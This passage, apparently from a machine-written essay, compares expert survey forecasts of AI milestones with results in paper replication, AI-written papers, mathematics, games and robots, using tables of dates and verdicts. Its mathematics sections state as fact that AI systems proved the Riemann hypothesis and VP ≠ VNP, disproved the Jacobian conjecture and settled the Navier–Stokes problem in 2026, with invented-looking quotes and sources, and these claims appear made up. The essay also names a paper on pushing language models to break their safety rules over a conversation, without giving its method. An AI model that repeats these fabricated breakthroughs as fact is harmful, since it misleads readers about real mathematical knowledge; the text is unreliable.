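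Other groups have improved agents' results by organising the work for them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes systems that record which training data helped, or that split the job into fixed stages of planning, data preparation, training and testing. Its own method generates many post-training tasks and trains a model on attempts at them, so that the model itself learns the skill.

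### Replicating a study

The 2023 respondents expected replication in 2035 and a new study in 2042, but the evidence from 2025 doesn't support that order very well. The order is intuitive, since a researcher with a new idea has to do everything a replicator does and also come up with the idea.

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, is the main test of replication. Agents had to reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference by writing all the code themselves, without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which break the papers into 8,316 small requirements. A language model marks each requirement as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted average of the marks. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41%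 after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model.

These percentages are easy to misread because they include partial credit. Suppose a marking scheme gives equal weight to writing the code, running it and getting the published results. An agent that earns 60%, 20% and 0% on those parts scores 27% overall without reproducing any results. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, marks only the code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which uses this variant, explains that it involves neither running the code nor checking the results. The same agent would score 60% on Code-Dev, so a high score there does not show that an agent has replicated a paper.

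However, the survey's standard is the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers report on whether a paper's main claims hold up. Volunteers may start from the paper's original code, which makes the challenge easier than PaperBench in one important way. CORE-Bench, a Princeton benchmark, covers the easier part of this work. An agent receives a paper's code and data and must install everything, run it and report the results. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% with marking errors corrected. But the benchmark's papers come from several sciences, not from leading machine-learning conferences, and a good reproducibility report should do more than rerun a program.

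By the end of 2025, agents could reliably repeat a computation when they had the code, but in the spring of that year they were still far from reproducing most papers without it. The milestone falls between these two tasks. If rerunning the code and writing up the result is enough, AI met the milestone about ten years earlier than forecast.

### Running a study and writing the paper

In March 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a paper produced entirely by its AI Scientist system had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. The system came up with the hypothesis, wrote and ran the code, made the figures and wrote the text. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. They gave the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

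This falls short of the milestone for two reasons. First, workshops often accept 60% to 70% of submissions, while the main conferences accept 20% to 30%, and Sakana judged that none of its papers was good enough for the main conference. Second, people chose which three of the system's papers to submit, and reviewers accepted only one of them. Choosing the best of many attempts is a form of human input, and probably an important one.

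A stronger case followed in May. The start-up Intology announced that ACL's main conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi on getting language models to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. ACL is the leading conference on language processing, but whether it also counts as "a leading machine learning conference" is debatable. Intology says that people made the figures and corrected the formatting. That fails the condition "without more input from humans" if it is read literally, though such help would be an odd reason to conclude that AI can't do research.

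One acceptance is also weak evidence of quality, because peer review is noisy. When the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 sent some submissions to two separate committees, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A system that produces enough mediocre papers will eventually have one accepted. However, the milestone requires only a paper that "could be accepted", and plenty of papers by humans are accepted by luck.

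AI got papers through review in the same spring that the best agent scored 21% on PaperBench, which tests agents at replicating papers. Replication has a fixed target, so an agent fails if it can't get one difficult experiment to work. An agent doing its own study can choose a question it can finish and report whatever it finds. Sakana's accepted paper, for example, described a training method that did not help, and it was submitted to a workshop that welcomes negative results. The survey's version is harder because someone else supplies the research question, but the system still decides how to study it. The respondents placed the two milestones seven years apart, as if a new study were replication plus extra work, which seems wrong for current systems.

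## Which mathematics, vision, game and robot milestones were met, and which were late?

AI is furthest ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, and the only two milestones already late are in video games. AI had met three of the remaining sixteen milestones by the end of 2025, and a robot met a fourth, the road race, in 2026. Whether another four have been met is disputed, and nobody has demonstrated the other eight. As before, the dates for the 2022 survey are the median answers that Alexander lists, and those for the 2023 survey are the years by which the aggregate forecast in Grace and colleagues gives a 50% chance of success.

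| Milestone | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | First shown | Verdict | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2027 | 2030–2033 | 2025 | Met | 2 |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 | Disputed | 11 if met |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | not asked | 2050 | 2026 | Disputed | 24 if met |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 2027 | 2035 | 2025 | Disputed | 2 if met |
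| Recognise an object seen once | 2027 | by 2030 | 2023 | Disputed | 4 if met |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2027 | by 2030 | 2023 | Met | 4 |
| Beat the best Go players with human-scale practice | 2032 | 2030–2033 | – | Not shown | – |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 2025 | by 2028 | – | Not shown | late by 1 or more |
| Play an unfamiliar game after ten minutes | 2032 | by 2030 | – | Not shown | – |
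| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2024 | by 2028 | – | Not shown | late by 2 or more |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2027 | by 2030 | 2020 | Met | 7 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2027 | by 2028 | – | Not shown | – |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2027 | by 2030 | – | Not shown | – |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2032 | 2030–2033 | 2026 | Met in 2026 | 6 |
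| Assemble any LEGO set | 2027 | 2030–2033 | – | Not shown | – |
| Wire a new house | not asked | 2040 | – | Not shown | – |

### The Putnam competition

Many of the undergraduates who enter the Putnam mathematics competition score close to zero. In 2016 the median respondent thought AI would match the best entrants in 2051. In 2022 the median forecast was 2027, which was nearly right.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. In November, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. Those problems had been online for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions in training.

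The 2025 contest, on 6 December, removed that doubt. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the exam and the other four later. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Together, these results make a strong case that the milestone was met, because it doesn't mention a time limit. A strict scorer could still object that eight solutions might not have matched the very best entrants and that the other four came too late.

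### A long-unsolved problem

The 2023 respondents expected this milestone last of all the 39 tasks, in 2050. At the end of 2025 there was little sign that they were wrong. AI systems had begun to settle some of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but mostly minor ones. In one case, Aristotle, a system built by the start-up Harmonic, solved an easier version of the question than Erdős probably meant.

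In the second half of 2026, AI settled four famous problems:

| Problem | Date | System | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | July | Claude Fable 5 | A mathematician suggested the problem |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September | An internal OpenAI model | People disagree about where the method came from |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Claude | A mathematician guided the approach |
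| VP ≠ VNP | November | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | AI wrote the proofs |

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. An example is F(x, y) = (x + y², y), which G(x, y) = (x − y², y) undoes. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches space near each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a function of the same type undoes the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample.

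Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the problem. This doesn't disqualify the result, because in the survey's description people supply the list of problems. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thinks a single counterexample matters much less than a proof would have. He may be right about how much mathematicians learn from it, but a counterexample still meets the milestone, which only requires a solution.

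The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems are both Millennium Prize problems, which the survey gives as examples. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is mostly about credit, but it also affects whether the milestone was met, because telling a model which method to try would count as human input.

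The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, every zero lies on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula gives this count to within about 1.1 million.

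Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge said he found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). He guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The milestone requires a solution "without more input from humans", so on a literal reading the proof does not meet it.

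The case for VP ≠ VNP is better. This problem dates from the late 1970s and compares two ways of getting a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

- determinant = ad − bc
- permanent = ad + bc

In larger tables, the permanent and the determinant are both sums of products, each made by multiplying one number from every row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of the products. With 30 rows there are about 2.7 × 10³² products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in about 20,000 steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

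Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The success of two rival companies' models makes it less likely that one expert's hints were essential. But people could still have suggested how to approach the proofs, so this doesn't quite settle whether the models worked without further input.

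The milestone is therefore disputed only because of the condition about human input. Whether or not it counts as met, the forecast looks far too late, because someone who expected AI to need until 2050 to do this alone would hardly have expected it to do most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

### Publishable theorems

To meet this milestone, a system must come up with theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". The 2022 median answer was 2037 and the 2023 aggregate was 2045. The gap is more likely to come from comparing a median with an aggregate than from respondents becoming more cautious, because Grace and colleagues found almost no change between the surveys in the fixed-probabilities answers.

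AI can clearly prove theorems that are important enough, and it now does so often. Axios' *AI is changing math* (September 2026) lists results by OpenAI's Astra model in six areas, including group theory, coding theory and combinatorics.

It is less clear that AI chooses its own theorems, since people had posed all four of the famous problems decades earlier. The best evidence that it does is from August 2026, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that in the attempt it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had previously proved this for at least 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes the resulting paper as the model's own writing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, took the result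 as evidence that AI can do "interesting mathematical research" and not only solve problems that people give it.

That is a step towards the milestone, but improving a known bound is a fairly obvious goal, and one example doesn't make it routine. Progress was also hard to forecast even a few months ahead. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from Claude's methods to the hypothesis itself, according to TechSpot. He may have been right about those methods, but the full proof came three months later.

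Another difficulty is that journals publish proofs for people to read. Alpöge's first version would fill more than 250,000 pages, although a version with 76,000 lines of Lean followed within days. Mathew similarly complained that one can check the Jacobian result but cannot "tell a story" about why it is true. An editor might well care about this, though the survey question is only whether the theorems are publishable.

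### Virtual physics and vision

The virtual-world milestone gives the example of an agent that experiments with a ball in a game engine and writes down Newton's laws. A language model could recite those from memory, so a fair test needs either unfamiliar laws or a program with no built-in knowledge of physics. *AI-Newton* (2025), from Peking University, describes such a program, which recovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation from simulated experiments. *NewtonBench* (2025) tests language models in simulated systems whose laws the researchers have altered, and lets the models choose their own experiments. The best models often found simple laws but did much worse when the systems were complicated or the measurements were noisy.

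Both tests give the system clean numerical data, whereas an agent in a game engine would have to work out what to measure. This could explain why the typical fixed-probabilities answer for the task was about 3.5 years longer in 2023 than in 2022, although the difference could also be due to chance.

Alexander's judges did not accept that AI could recognise an object after seeing it once, which is harder than grouping similar images. *Personalize Segment Anything Model with One Shot* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that was given one picture of an object with its outline marked and had to find the same object in other pictures. The model's outlines overlapped the correct ones by about 95% on average, but the test covered only 40 objects and did not measure how well people do. It is also hard to find an object that is new to a model trained on much of the web, and the survey's own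 example, the platypus, would no longer be new to such a model.

The milestone of making a video from a new angle was more clearly met. *Zip-NeRF* (2023), by Barron and colleagues at Google, describes a method that turns 1,000 to 2,000 photographs of a house into a 3D model, then uses the model to make a smooth video along any path through the rooms. One minute of ordinary video contains about 1,800 frames, and by 2023 apps such as Luma could build similar models from phone videos. The method can't show a room that the camera never entered, but the survey doesn't seem to require that.

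### Games

Alexander shortens the Atari milestone to beating "the best human Atari players" and leaves open whether AI has met it, but the description respondents read required only better scores than professional game testers. In 2020, Google DeepMind's Agent57 outscored a professional tester on all 57 games in the standard set. "All Atari games" could mean Atari's full catalogue of hundreds, but the survey's note on the other Atari task cites the percentage of games that an earlier program had won, which makes sense only for a standard set. If the milestone means that set, AI had met it two years before the 2022 survey, as it had with poker.

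Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice, but several of the other game milestones limit practice. The second Atari task requires a system to outperform novices after 20 minutes of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Ye and colleagues, introduced EfficientZero, which matched the tester on about half of 26 games after two hours. That is six times the allowed practice, but novices are easier to beat than a tester. Researchers usually report results at two hours because that is the standard benchmark's limit, so a system might already meet the milestone without anyone having checked.

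The gap is larger in Go. The survey puts a champion's lifetime practice at about 50,000 games. KataGo, an unusually efficient program from 2019, became stronger than any human after about 4.2 million games against itself, 84 times as many as the champion plays.

The closest test for unfamiliar games may be ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. People can work them out, but the leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so this score is a poor guide to what they can do now. The milestone also covers large commercial games, and there seems to be no public test that picks them at random.

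The StarCraft II milestone is late by the 2022 survey's median forecast of 2025. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019, when it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It missed two conditions because it still lost to some of the best players and received a list of units and their positions through a special interface instead of video of the screen. DeepMind then turned to other projects. Other groups have since built strong StarCraft programs, but most of these also use the interface, and language-model agents usually play from text summaries against the game's built-in opponents. No leading lab seems to have seriously tried to play from video alone.

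Angry Birds is later still, with a median answer of 2024. It has had a yearly AI competition since 2012, but the entrants are mostly small university teams. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (Xue et al., 2023) tested many programs on new levels of a similar game and found them all well below human players. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested general models that accept images, which often described the physics correctly but could not turn this into accurate shots. These attempts had far fewer resources than AlphaStar. Both games may still have become feasible on time without anyone showing it.

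However, the 2022 dates make the record look better than it is. By the 2016 median answers, three more of the undemonstrated milestones would be late: Atari after 20 minutes (2021), laundry (2021.5) and Go (2024.5). The 2022 respondents put these three milestones five to eight years later.

### Robots

Videos of robots folding laundry are common, but they can mislead. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted one of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then said that it could not yet do this on its own. Even an honest video may show the best of many attempts, so measured speed and reliability are better evidence:

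| System | Year | Items | Folded per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedFolding (University of California, Berkeley) | 2022 | Crumpled garments | 30–40 | 93% |
| DYNA-1 (Dyna Robotics) | 2025 | Napkins | about 35 | 99.4% |

DYNA-1 folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60% of human speed by the company's estimate. This is impressive reliability, but napkins are easier to fold than clothes. A shop employee who takes 20 seconds per shirt folds 180 an hour, about five times as many items as either robot. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence have folded varied clothes in unfamiliar homes, but they are also slow, so the milestone has not yet been met, with a year left before the date forecast in the 2022 survey.

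Running improved much faster. Beijing held half-marathons for humanoid robots in April 2025 and April 2026, on a course beside the one for human runners:

| Runner | Half-marathon | 5 km at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Winning robot, 2025 (Tiangong Ultra) | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| Winning robot, 2026 (made by Honor) | 50:26 | 11:57 |
| Human world record | about 57 minutes | about 13:30 |

The 2026 winner held a faster pace than the human 5 km road record of 12:49, over more than four times the distance. It also steered itself, which the milestone doesn't require. It didn't race the world's fastest people over exactly 5 km, but it is hard to see how they could have beaten it.

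LEGO assembly requires much finer control. In 2025 the start-up Generalist showed a robot copying structures that a person had just built from a few bricks. A large set has thousands of pieces, some of them tiny, and the robot would have to follow the printed instructions. An early mistake can spoil the whole model, and a robot that places each piece correctly 99.9% of the time would finish a 1,000-piece set without an error only about 37% of the time.

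Robots that can wire a house appear to be further away. Construction companies already use robots such as Hilti's Jaibot to drill holes in ceilings, but an electrician also has to pull cable through walls, connect it in cramped boxes and test the circuits. The forecast date is 2040, so there is still plenty of time to develop robots that can do these tasks.
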